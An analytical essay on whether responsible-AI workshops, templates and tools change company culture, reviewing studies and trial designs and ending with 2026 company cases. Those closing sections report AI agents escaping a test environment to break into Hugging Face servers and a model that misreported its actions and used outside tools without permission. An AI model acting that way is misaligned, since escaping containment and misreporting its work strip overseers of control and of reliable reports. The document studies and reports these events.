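All 15 would recommend the template, but only seven would commit to using it again, while the other eight were neutral or unwilling. In the interviews, they mainly objected to its length and its poor fit with some fields, such as the theory of reinforcement learning. One intern had found it very useful for thinking of new research but was unsure about completing it voluntarily. The intern would do so "if properly incentivized", for example if the team were going to discuss it at a meeting.

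The answers of the 12 who said the template had convinced them are hard to interpret, because someone who already cared about harm could truthfully say it had "further convinced" them. Seven disagreed that it had helped them overcome practical obstacles, and the interviews suggested that they hadn't noticed any, whereas the full-time researchers interviewed earlier had described many. An intern without a product manager pressing for a release may find it easier to be thorough.

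It is also unclear how many harms the interns would have missed without the template, because the study had no comparison group. Most of them thought the template had helped them identify harms, but Deng and colleagues chose not to analyse the completed templates because that would have revealed unpublished research. The ratings are less informative than the account of one intern, who was developing technology for blind people and had assumed that it could do no harm. While filling in the template, the intern discovered unintended consequences and planned to change the design. The study ended too early to show whether this happened.

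Deng and colleagues suggest a stronger test, in which some researchers write impact statements with the template, others write them without it, and investigators compare the quality of the statements. It would show whether the template helps researchers anticipate impacts, but not whether it changes their research.

### Controlled experiments

The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues doesn't name the two controlled experiments it counted or report their effect sizes. One of them may be Karen Boyd's *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021), which the review lists. A datasheet is a document that describes what a dataset contains, how its creators collected it and what they meant it for. Boyd asked 23 participants to think aloud while solving a machine-learning problem with a deliberately problematic dataset, and gave 11 of them a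 datasheet. Those 11 mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the other 12.

Recording what engineers say while they work gives better evidence than asking them afterwards whether they learned something. But with groups of 11 and 12, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The participants also had no launch date to meet and nothing to lose by raising a concern. At work, someone may notice a harm and still keep quiet, as the junior researcher with the face-swapping algorithm did.

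McNamara and colleagues' experiment on a professional code of ethics was somewhat larger and found no effect on decisions. If they divided their 105 professional developers evenly, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.55 standard deviations, so the result casts doubt on a large effect but not on a small one. The two results are compatible, because a datasheet gives an engineer facts about the data she is using, such as who is missing from it, whereas a code gives her general principles that she may already accept.

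### Tools that suggest harms

Zijie Wang and colleagues (2024) designed Farsight, a tool for people who prototype applications with large language models. According to Deng and colleagues, Wang's team developed it with 10 AI practitioners so that it would fit into the early stages of their work. When a developer writes a prompt, Farsight displays news reports about related AI incidents. It also uses a language model to suggest who the application might affect and how, and the developer can edit these suggestions.

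Wang and colleagues then ran a user study with 42 people who build such prototypes. After using Farsight, participants were better able to identify a prompt's possible harms on their own. This is a more demanding measure than counting the harms on a developer's screen, because most of those could have come from the language model. The result suggests that participants learned something, but it does not show whether they were still looking for harms months later or built anything differently.

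Such tools can also give developers false confidence. The review describes data scientists who trusted charts meant to explain a model without fully understanding them, and explained away its suspicious behaviour. In another study it cites, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit, appropriate or not, and tried to justify their model with the ones they picked. A developer could similarly treat a harm as unimportant because Farsight didn't suggest it.

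Many other exercises have been tested only for usability. *Ethics Pathways* (Cha, Pillai and Wong, 2024) describes an activity in which researchers use cards to map how they dealt with a past ethical problem, including the paths they could have taken instead. Cha and colleagues refined the activity through six playtests, one of which concerned a junior researcher trying to uphold ethical standards in a company's research project. They aimed more to understand researchers' experiences than to change their conduct.

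Stanford University has tried requiring researchers to describe the risks their project poses to society, and commit to ways of reducing them, before they can receive certain grants. A panel of academics discusses the statement with the researchers. Michael Bernstein and colleagues evaluated this process in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021). Of the researchers they asked, 58% felt it had influenced the design of their project (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%), and all were willing to go through it again.

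That willingness contrasts with the interns' reluctance to use the template again, but people who depend on a grant programme have a reason to be agreeable about its rules. The 58% figure is also self-reported and comes from a university, but it concerns changes to the work itself, which few of the other trials covered.

| Trial | What the evidence covers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Google's workshops (over 70) | Facilitators' impressions of awareness, decisions and norms | None |
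| Impact assessment template (15 interns) | Satisfaction, and participants' own view of whether they noticed more harms | None |
| Datasheets (23 participants) | Ethical issues that participants mentioned during a task | 12 participants without a datasheet |
| Code of ethics (168 students and developers) | Decisions in an experiment | Participants without the instruction to consider the code |
| Farsight (42 prototypers) | Satisfaction, and harms that participants identified unaided | Before and after use |
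| Stanford's review | Satisfaction, and reported changes to project design | None |

None of these trials applied the stricter test of whether engineers who joined a team later picked up its new habits.

### The charge that the exercises are for show

Critics suspect that companies hold workshops and fill in assessments mainly to look responsible. Scholars call it performative accountability when companies appear committed to accountability but undermine public values in practice. When Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan completed the impact assessment template for their own research, the harms they listed included false confidence and the belief that an assessment is enough without any action. They also warned that companies could use the template for ethics washing, which means cultivating an ethical image instead of behaving ethically.

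Most of these exercises take place in private, which could suggest that they aren't for show, but companies may still present them to outsiders later. The 2026 review cites Lauren Edelman's research on how American companies responded to anti-discrimination law. They set up formal procedures, which courts treated as evidence of due diligence even where the underlying practices hadn't changed. An impact assessment in a company's files could protect the company in the same way, even if the researcher who wrote it was sincere.

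An exercise can also become a formality without anyone intending it. Practitioners in several of the reviewed studies feared that a lack of time and staff was turning their work into box-ticking. Making an exercise compulsory doesn't necessarily prevent this. Ashurst and colleagues examined the impact statements that NeurIPS required in 2020 and found their quality uneven. Two of the experts who advised on the template worried that even a library of good examples would tempt researchers to copy the answers.

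Defenders present the exercises as only part of what companies should do. Lange and colleagues describe the workshops as a complement to Google's review boards and other formal controls. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan call self-assessment an initial step, and want outside experts to evaluate the results and affected communities to be able to contest them. They also want companies to count the work in job descriptions and performance reviews. One of their experts said the quality of assessments improved drastically when researchers at the expert's organisation learned that their managers and some top executives would read them. This is one person's impression, but a company could test it by telling only half its researchers who will read their answers.

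An audience member at Zevenbergen's talk asked how ethical intentions could survive when profit drives decisions. Zevenbergen replied that Google earns money when people use its products, which they do because they trust the company, and that this trust depends largely on whether they see it as ethical. He conceded that the argument is weaker where people have few alternatives. It also gives the company little reason to consider people who aren't customers, such as the sister in the invented scenario.

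A company could answer the charge by publishing what happened to its responsibility objectives, with separate figures for those that cost it money or lost it users. Suppose its workshops produced 200 objectives, of which 150 cost almost nothing and 50 were expensive. If 145 of the cheap ones and five of the expensive ones reached the finished products, the company could truthfully report that it had met 75% of its objectives, even though it had met only 10% of the expensive ones.

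## Combining methods to measure a change in culture

The team that ran Google's workshops acknowledges, in *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, that it lacks systematic data on whether engineers carry out their responsibility objectives or whether any change in team norms lasts. No single method could supply that data. Surveys record the norms people report, interviews bring out their reasons, observation shows how they behave, and project records show what the company decided.

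A hypothetical team builds software for planning shop workers' shifts. After a workshop, its average agreement with "we have plenty of chances to discuss ethical questions" rises from 3.4 to 4.2 on a six-point scale. An engineer explains in an interview that the manager now opens each weekly meeting by asking how the software might affect shop staff. An observer notices that the manager waits about ten seconds for an answer. In the bug tracker, one engineer has warned that the software gives parents too little notice of their shifts, and the manager has closed the report without changing anything. All four sources are accurate, but a researcher with only the survey would report that the workshop had succeeded.

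Observers can also notice who isn't speaking. At one Google workshop, a senior manager presented the project's ethical considerations as justifications for decisions the team had already made. He posted his thoughts in the shared chat while everyone was supposed to be reflecting alone, and the junior engineers mostly deferred to him. The facilitators then collected written answers before anyone spoke, and by the afternoon the junior engineers were challenging his points.

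A mixed-methods study combines quantitative and qualitative data so that each helps to interpret the other. This works best when the methods have different weaknesses. Surveys and interviews both depend on what employees are willing to say. If engineers suspect that their manager will see their answers, both may be too favourable, and agreement between them is then only weak evidence that either is accurate.

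### Three ways to combine surveys and interviews

*Guiding Principles for Mixed Methods Research in Software Engineering* (Storey, Hoda and colleagues, 2025) describes several designs, three of which suit a study of culture.

Researchers can run a survey first and then hold interviews to explain the results. This order works when they already know what to ask. They can choose interviewees from teams with surprising scores, but if they asked the wrong questions in the survey, they will find out too late to correct them.

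Interviewing employees before surveying them is useful when researchers don't yet know which questions matter or how employees will understand them. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), researchers interviewed 22 people at Microsoft about the qualities they valued in colleagues and AI tools, then surveyed 1,534 to learn which qualities mattered most. Starting with a few interviews would also help in a study of social impact, by revealing misunderstandings like those that Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan found among industry researchers. Storey and colleagues advise against surveying people who have already been interviewed, because the interview may influence their answers.

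The third design collects both kinds of data at once. It is useful when researchers have access for only a short time, or when a reorganisation might change the culture between stages. *Barriers to GenAI Integration During Large-Scale Agile Transformation* (2026) used interviews alongside a survey on AI use that the company had designed for itself. Using an existing survey saves time, but researchers can't choose its questions.

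Researchers can measure change with these designs only by repeating them. For example, they could use interviews to write a survey, then run the survey alongside new interviews before and after a workshop.

### Cybersecurity culture at DNV

*When Technology Isn't Enough* (Bach, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey followed by interviews at DNV, a Norwegian risk-management company that operates in more than 100 countries. The study was about cybersecurity, not the social impact of products, and measured the culture only once, but it is a useful example of what interviews can add to a survey.

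DNV regularly tests its staff with fake phishing emails, which imitate attempts to steal passwords. The researchers picked units in two countries whose results differed and asked whether culture could explain the difference. Their questionnaire had 62 statements about knowledge, attitudes and behaviour, which employees rated from 1 to 5. Of these, 58 came from two established scales. The researchers wrote the other four, on company policies and on whether the business had made security a priority.

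| | Country 1 | Country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited to the survey | 258 | 113 |
| Answered | 174 (67%) | 34 (30%) |
| External workers among those who answered | 97 | 0 |
| Field workers among those who answered | 134 | 0 |
| Range of average scores | 3.86 to 4.63 | 3.94 to 4.68 |
| Interviewed | 20 | 10 |

Only one of nine measures differed significantly between the countries. Respondents in Country 2 better understood that no digital platform is completely secure. But with 34 respondents in Country 2, the survey was likely to detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. The two groups also did different jobs, so even a clear difference might have been due to their jobs rather than their country.

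The interviews changed the interpretation of several survey results. Country 2 had a policy against links in emails, and some employees had reported the survey invitation as phishing because it contained one. The low response there therefore wasn't good evidence that people didn't care about security. Incident reporting was among the highest-scoring measures in both countries, and interviewees said they would feel comfortable reporting a problem, but most had only ever reported phishing emails and weren't sure what else was worth reporting. A company could get a similarly misleading score on social impact if its engineers felt free to raise concerns but only thought to raise them about privacy.

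In Country 1, external workers had scored lower than permanent staff on familiarity with security policies. Interviewees said this was because external workers often lacked access to the company's internal systems and training. However, the interviews included no external workers, so this explanation comes entirely from their colleagues.

The paper contradicts itself about which country did better in the phishing tests. It first says Country 1 did, but later tries to explain why Country 1 did worse, and suggests that the policy on links helped Country 2 do well. If Country 2 actually did worse, that explanation fails. All four authors worked for DNV, and the survey invitations were copied to the company's senior representative in each country, which may have encouraged favourable answers.

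### The nearest studies of responsible AI

No published study seems to have combined surveys, interviews and project records inside one technology company to measure a change in its responsible AI culture. Some studies combine methods across many employers. Smith and colleagues interviewed product managers before surveying a different group. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) used a survey of AI practitioners, followed by ten interviews with respondents. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025) followed its interviews with a survey that drew 51 responses. Such studies can compare practitioners' views, but they can't track how one company's culture changes.

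*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combined observation with interviews. In 2023 the researchers spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation, and they interviewed two members of its governance team and three data scientists. The governance team had written templates and training modules and coached people in using them. In the project meetings the researchers attended, responsible AI (RAI) came up only once, in passing. One data scientist skipped the template's sections on fairness and validation. Another, when asked about possible concerns, immediately said there were none.

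One team filled in its assessment templates afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied. A researcher who only counted completed templates would have recorded this as good practice.

Nahar and colleagues then tested a remedy on 29 practitioners recruited elsewhere. Each participant looked for possible harms in their own project, first without help and then after reading two AI-generated stories. A randomly chosen group read generic stories, and the rest read stories written to be surprising, severe and concrete. The generic-story group spent 8.3 minutes on the second attempt, up from 7.5 on the first. The other group spent 16.6 minutes, up from 5.4. They also found an average of 1.38 new categories of harm, compared with 0.31 in the generic-story group.

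Two months later the researchers wrote to 25 participants, and nine replied. Six of the nine had read the striking stories, and all six described changes to their work, such as recruiting a more diverse group of people for data collection. People who had changed something were probably more likely to reply, and nobody checked their projects to confirm the changes. The study therefore describes one organisation's culture in detail and reports promising results with people from other organisations, but it provides no evidence that the stories would change the first organisation.

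### An evaluation with forty teams

A large company could run a stronger test. For example, a hypothetical company with 40 product teams of eight people could draw lots to choose 20 teams for a workshop and give the other 20 the same workshop a year later. All 320 people would complete a survey of team norms before the first workshop and again after six months. At six months, each team would also spend an hour reviewing the same fictional product, and outside assessors who don't know which teams had the workshop would count the harms each team identifies.

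The 320 answers provide less information than answers from 320 unconnected people would. Members of a team share a manager and sit in the same meetings, so their answers tend to be alike. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that lies between teams, is 0.2 here. This is within the range for departments in the single-organisation survey that Huhtala and colleagues summarised.

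The design effect is the factor by which this similarity reduces the useful sample. For teams of *m* people with an intraclass correlation of ρ, it is

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ = 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4

The survey is therefore equivalent to about 133 independent answers (320 / 2.4), or 67 in each group. At the usual 5% significance level, the smallest difference that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8 × √(2/67), or 0.48 standard deviations. Allowing for the small number of teams raises this to about 0.5.

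An analyst who ignored the teams would put the figure at 0.31. If the workshop had no effect, that analyst would have about a 21% chance of finding a significant difference, instead of the intended 5%.

If the workshop's true effect were 0.3 standard deviations, the trial would have only about a 40% chance of detecting it. Adding teams helps more than adding people to each team. With 80 teams of eight, the smallest detectable difference falls to about 0.35, but with 40 teams of 16 it falls only to about 0.45. Adjusting for each team's score in the first survey also helps. If teams' average scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7, this adjustment alone lowers the smallest detectable difference to about 0.35.

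Some published effects are much larger. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) reports that scores for awareness of ethical issues rose by 1.43 standard deviations after a group discussion, and scores for reasoning about consequences by 1.28. Both figures compare the same people before and after the discussion. In the 40-team trial, the comparison teams would show how much scores rise from answering the same questions twice. But researchers need the review exercise and the records to tell how much of the remaining gain comes from workshop participants learning which answers the organisers hope for.

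### Outcomes from project records

Before the trial starts, researchers have to define what counts as a design change. They could count any change to a product that alters who might be harmed or how badly, whatever reason the team gives for it. The comparison teams show how many such changes would have happened without the workshop. The people who classify the changes shouldn't know which teams had the workshop, so somebody would first need to remove revealing phrases such as "responsibility objective" from the documents.

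The number of concerns is harder to interpret. A team that records 12 concerns may be building a more dangerous product than a team that records three, or it may be looking harder for problems. The researchers could learn more by recording whether the team changed the product in response to each concern, gave a reason for not changing it, or never replied, along with the estimated cost of a fix. They should count a concern as resolved only if the team made a change or explained its refusal. They should also report those two outcomes separately, because otherwise a team could appear to resolve every concern without changing the product.

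Delayed launches are the most convincing outcome, because the company has to give something up, but they are probably rare. If two of the 20 comparison teams postponed a launch over a social concern, the difference would be statistically significant only if at least nine of the 20 workshop teams did the same. If delays are that rare, researchers would learn more by interviewing everyone involved in each one.

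Companies may already hold other useful records. According to Deng and colleagues, recent studies describe practitioners building internal databases of model failures and user-reported incidents. Researchers could check whether workshop teams had foreseen more of the problems later recorded in these databases. The version history of an assessment template would also show whether a team filled it in before or after choosing a design. The team that Nahar and colleagues described did so afterwards.

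### When the sources disagree

Conflicting results can be informative if researchers know what would explain them.

| Survey | Interviews | Records | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score rises | People describe more open discussion | No more design changes than in comparison teams | Teams notice harms but can't act on them | Who refused the concerns, and why |
| Score rises | People can't give an example | No difference | Participants learned which answers to give | How many harms they found in the review exercise |
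| Score falls | People describe problems they used to overlook | More concerns lead to changes | Participants judge their team more strictly | Whether assessors saw better discussion |
| No change | People say little has changed | More completed assessments | Paperwork has increased | Whether teams wrote the assessments before choosing a design |

The third row shows why researchers should write down their interpretations before they see the results. A fall in the score may mean that people have become more demanding. But if researchers think of this explanation only after a disappointing survey, they can interpret any outcome as a success.

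### Turnover, reorganisations and spillover

People will leave during the six months, and others will stop answering. *Evaluating the Impact of a Yoga-Based Intervention on Software Engineers' Well-Being* (2025) describes a trial in which 29 people in the yoga group completed the first survey and 14 completed the last.

If two members of every team dropped out of the 40-team trial, the smallest difference it could detect would rise only from about 0.5 to 0.52. The greater danger is that the people who leave differ from those who stay. If six members of a team rate its openness at 4 and two rate it at 2, the average is 3.5. If the two critics then quit, the average rises to 4 although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers should therefore compare the first and second answers of the same people, and check whether critics were more likely to leave the workshop teams than the other teams.

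Researchers can study newcomers to see whether teams pass on their new habits. If each team hired one person after the workshop, researchers could compare 20 newcomers with 20 others. That comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so a company would have to keep hiring and measuring for several years to learn much.

Reorganisations can separate a team from the project its members discussed in a workshop. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* describes a team whose project changed in a restructuring shortly after its workshop, and which eventually shelved its responsibility objectives. Researchers should keep such teams in the analysis, in the group to which they were first assigned, because a workshop in a large company has to be effective despite reorganisations. They should report separately how many teams broke up.

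The same Google team had also made a presentation and an internal website about the ethics of its product area, and the presentation drew interest from neighbouring teams. This kind of spread is good for the company, but it can make a trial underestimate a workshop's effect. If a workshop improves norms by 0.5 standard deviations and contact with the workshop teams improves the comparison teams' norms by 0.2, the measured difference is only 0.3, which is probably too small for the trial to detect. The company could assign whole departments to the workshop, but it might have only eight, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. An easier precaution is to choose teams that rarely work together and ask the comparison teams at the end what they have heard about the workshop.

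### Who sees the answers and the results

Combining methods makes it easier to identify people. Storey and colleagues warn that someone could match an interview to a survey response through demographic details, or to emails, chats and code. On a team of eight, a job title and a starting year may be enough to identify someone. *Teaching and Learning Ethnography for Software Engineering Contexts* (2024) points out that researchers can often hide a company's name from the public but may be unable to hide team members from their own employer. Many managers don't want to look as if they are using researchers to spy on staff, so they have their own reason to accept limits.

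The interview invitation that a large technology company circulated for Smith and colleagues included an assurance that the company wouldn't see the data. The 40-team trial needs a similar promise. Outside researchers could hold the answers, link them to project records with a code for each team, and give the company only the averages for the two groups of 20 teams. This would prevent managers from helping a team with poor scores, but also from punishing it.

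As in embedded research, the company shouldn't be able to block an unfavourable conclusion. *Action Research with Industrial Software Engineering* (2024) says a company must be able to ask researchers to leave out its name or project details. Researchers can leave out both and still publish whether the workshop worked. Deng and colleagues warn that outside evaluators aren't truly independent when a company commissions them, because the company chooses what they assess and on what terms.

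A company that publishes results can still mislead readers by choosing which outcomes to report. If a workshop had no effect on any of ten unrelated outcomes, at least one would still have a 22% chance of showing a significant improvement. Researchers can prevent this by publicly registering one main outcome and their method of analysis before the trial begins, as Smith and colleagues preregistered their survey. For a claim about what companies build, the main outcome should come from the project records.

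## Company cases: programmes, dismissals and safety decisions

Without trials like the one with 40 teams, outsiders rely mostly on a company's own descriptions of its programmes, and on disputes that reporters uncover, to learn how well its culture withstands commercial pressure.

Four things could explain what a company did in such a case: shared norms, formal authority (from a written rule or the chain of command), commercial incentives, and pressure from regulators, journalists and other outsiders. Usually several operate at once, so it matters whether anyone has a record that could show which ones influenced the company.

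### Microsoft's programme in 2021

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that users soon manipulated into posting abuse. The company apologised, and in 2018 it adopted responsible AI principles. The World Economic Forum's *4 lessons on designing responsible, ethical tech* summarises a 2021 case study of what followed, written with the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University.

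Microsoft divided its central work on responsible AI among three groups. The Aether committee gave scientific and engineering advice. The Office of Responsible AI handled policy, sensitive uses and education. RAISE, an engineering group, helped teams adopt tools. Experts called Responsible AI Champs advised colleagues throughout the company, which had more than 145,000 people. Teams also had to follow steps set out in a Responsible AI Standard.

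Teams could also use workshops, a role-playing game called Judgment Call, and software that looks for groups of people for whom a model makes unusually many errors. The software might have revealed the hand-tremor problem to the invented age-estimation team, but only if the data recorded who had a tremor.

The programme also included incentives. In Microsoft's Cognition group, which worked on computer vision and augmented reality, employees agreed a responsible AI goal with their managers as part of their regular performance reviews. Microsoft was extending this to other teams.

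The World Economic Forum's first lesson is that responsible innovation begins with culture change, and it credits the "growth mindset" that Satya Nadella promoted after becoming chief executive in 2014. The case doesn't establish this, because the public embarrassment over Tay, the rules in the Standard and the incentives from performance goals also fit as explanations. The article lists Custom Neural Voice, which makes synthetic voices, among the products that the programme improved, but makes no comparison with similar products built without it.

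Microsoft could have learned more from the way it introduced the performance goals. Cognition had the goals before other teams did, but all the teams worked under the same Standard and the same chief executive. If Cognition had started making more design changes than the teams still waiting, the goals would have been the likely reason. The comparison would have been imperfect, since Cognition may have gone first because its managers were already keen.

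### What Microsoft changed later

In June 2022 Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, published a second version of the Standard and announced that the company would retire features that inferred people's emotions, gender or age from images of their faces. This decision is better evidence than a list of tools, because Microsoft gave up something it had been selling. The Standard gave the decision a formal basis, but facial analysis had also attracted years of public criticism, and the features may have earned little. Sales figures and the dates of the internal reviews would show how hard it was for Microsoft to follow the rule.

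Nine months later, Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in the newsletter Platformer that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team. The team had created Judgment Call and helped designers apply the company's principles. It had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. According to Platformer, an executive had told the team that senior leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft replied that it still had its Office of Responsible AI and had, over six years, increased the number of people working on responsible AI across its products.

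Both accounts could be accurate. Microsoft kept the office that wrote the rules and cut a team that helped designers think of harms the rules didn't cover. Commercial urgency is a plausible explanation, because the last cut came during a race to release generative AI, but that cut was also part of company-wide layoffs. Design documents from the products the team had advised on could show whether designers still found as many problems as early without the team's help.

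Microsoft's latest document, a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct published in September, covers the conduct of models rather than employees. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft wasn't yet using the draft in training and intended a revised version to guide development from 2027. For now the code is a stated value in Schein's sense. It would become more than that if Microsoft held back a profitable model for breaking it.

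### Google in 2020 and Meta in 2022

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team in late 2020, when managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take the Google authors' names off it. She set conditions for staying and said she would agree a date to leave if Google didn't meet them. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation with immediate effect, but Gebru said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, wrote that the paper overlooked relevant work and had reached internal reviewers a day before the deadline, although they needed two weeks. More than 2,600 Google employees signed a protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for the doubts the episode had caused among staff, but Gebru didn't return.

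Managers had the authority to settle the dispute, and the support of thousands of colleagues didn't reverse their decision. That authority doesn't explain why they objected to this paper, though. Some colleagues said that reviewers often approved papers at short notice. Google's log of review requests could show how often the two-week rule had delayed papers that were less awkward for the company.

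In September 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, a group of about two dozen engineers, ethicists and others who advised product teams on possible harms. Meta said it remained committed to the team's goals and that most members would do similar work elsewhere in the company. Meta's revenue had just fallen for the first time and it was cutting costs, so incentives are a likely explanation. But spreading specialists among product teams can bring them closer to decisions. Staffing records from a year later would show how many were still working on harms, and whether product teams consulted them before or after choosing a design.

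### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and its website later listed 1,171.

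Unlike many employee letters, which set worried staff against their managers, this letter was signed by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and by the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that companies and countries were under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. If people with that much authority share a concern and still feel unable to act on it, changing the norms of their engineering teams won't remove the obstacle. This fits the structural critique, and the incentives in this case come from rivalry between companies.

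John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, gave a different reason for signing. He thought the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need ways to coordinate. Whether common knowledge is enough depends on what a company gains by racing ahead of a slower rival. In an invented example, two companies each value a future in which both slow down at 8, and one in which both race at 4. A company that slows down alone gets 1.

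| Value of racing while the rival slows down | Best choice if the rival slows down | Best choice if the rival races | What would get both to slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Slow down (8 against 7) | Race (4 against 1) | Confidence that the other will do so |
| 10 | Race (10 against 8) | Race (4 against 1) | A way to detect racing and penalise it |

A public letter could help in the first row, much as the anonymous poll helped the team of ten. In the second row, both companies could sign it sincerely and keep racing. The signatories asked for technical and governance tools, implying that goodwill might not be enough.

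The letter is little evidence of whether employees can safely criticise their own company, because signing it didn't require them to. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the proposal, Meta declined to comment and Google didn't immediately respond. A sceptic could add that executives lose nothing by asking a government to solve a problem they help to create. Training schedules from before and after July would be a stronger test, particularly if they showed that a signatory's company slowed down while its rivals didn't.

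### OpenAI's pause in August

On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* refers to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. The company's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for the most serious risks, defines that level.

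Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring added under the new safeguards required about 20% more computing. If OpenAI's total computing stayed the same, it could do only 1 / 1.2, or 83%, as much of the monitored work as before. Devoting that much computing to safeguards is better evidence of commitment than publishing a principle.

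The cause of the commitment is less clear. The framework gave OpenAI a formal reason to act, but the company had also just had to admit that its agents had broken into another firm's servers, and it was preparing for new laws. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate framework explaining how its practices fitted California's and the European Union's rules for frontier AI.

Commercial motives may have made the pause easier. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI faced public warnings from former researchers and employee resignations in September, while demand for Astra had left it so short of computing capacity that it stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. If the shortage had already begun in August, pausing a training run could have freed capacity for paying customers. Minutes from the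 August meetings and records of where the freed capacity went would help to show how far caution, rather than the shortage, motivated the pause. By September, chief executive Sam Altman was talking to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which carried the news from Reuters, also attributed the decision to concerns researchers had raised during internal testing.

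Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press story, adds that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

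Researchers noticed a problem and reported it, and the company changed its plans. This looks like the link that the earlier studies rarely documented. But it is weak evidence of a culture in which people speak up, because testing the model was part of the researchers' job. A bad result on a planned test is much easier to report than an unprompted worry like that of the junior researcher with the face-swapping algorithm.

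Formal authority explains more. Jain said the model ["didn't quite meet the bar"], which implies that OpenAI had a standard and someone who could enforce it. Incentives probably favoured the same decision, because customers who pay for an agent don't want it to exceed their instructions and then misreport what it did. The fault was therefore a product defect as well as a danger. In that respect the case is more like the crane-safety fault that an employer investigated at once than like a harm to people who aren't customers.

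The decision may also have been a smaller sacrifice than it first appears. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI also faced strong outside pressure. It had disclosed that its agents had accessed American and Australian government websites in unintended ways, although IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) notes that the reports didn't connect those incidents with GPT-6.1 Astra. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement.

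The best evidence of whether the safety standard stopped the release would be the written standard, with its date. Suppose it allowed a model to misreport its actions in no more than 2% of test tasks, and GPT-6.1 Astra did so in 5%. The standard plausibly stopped the release if OpenAI set the limit in August, before seeing the result, but if somebody chose 2% afterwards, it only recorded a decision made for other reasons. If OpenAI had released an earlier model that scored 4%, something other than the test results must have changed over the summer. OpenAI's sales forecast for the model would also help, because a standard that has only ever stopped releases with low expected sales may not stop one with high expected sales.

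### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Three days after OpenAI shelved the model, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three members of its safety staff, whom it later identified as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, but did not say what the information was or who had received it. Early coverage, such as Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), mentioned claims that some material had gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

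The researchers responded with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and the company defended the dismissals on 9 October. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, covers both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called the matter a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

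Korbak said he was told he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

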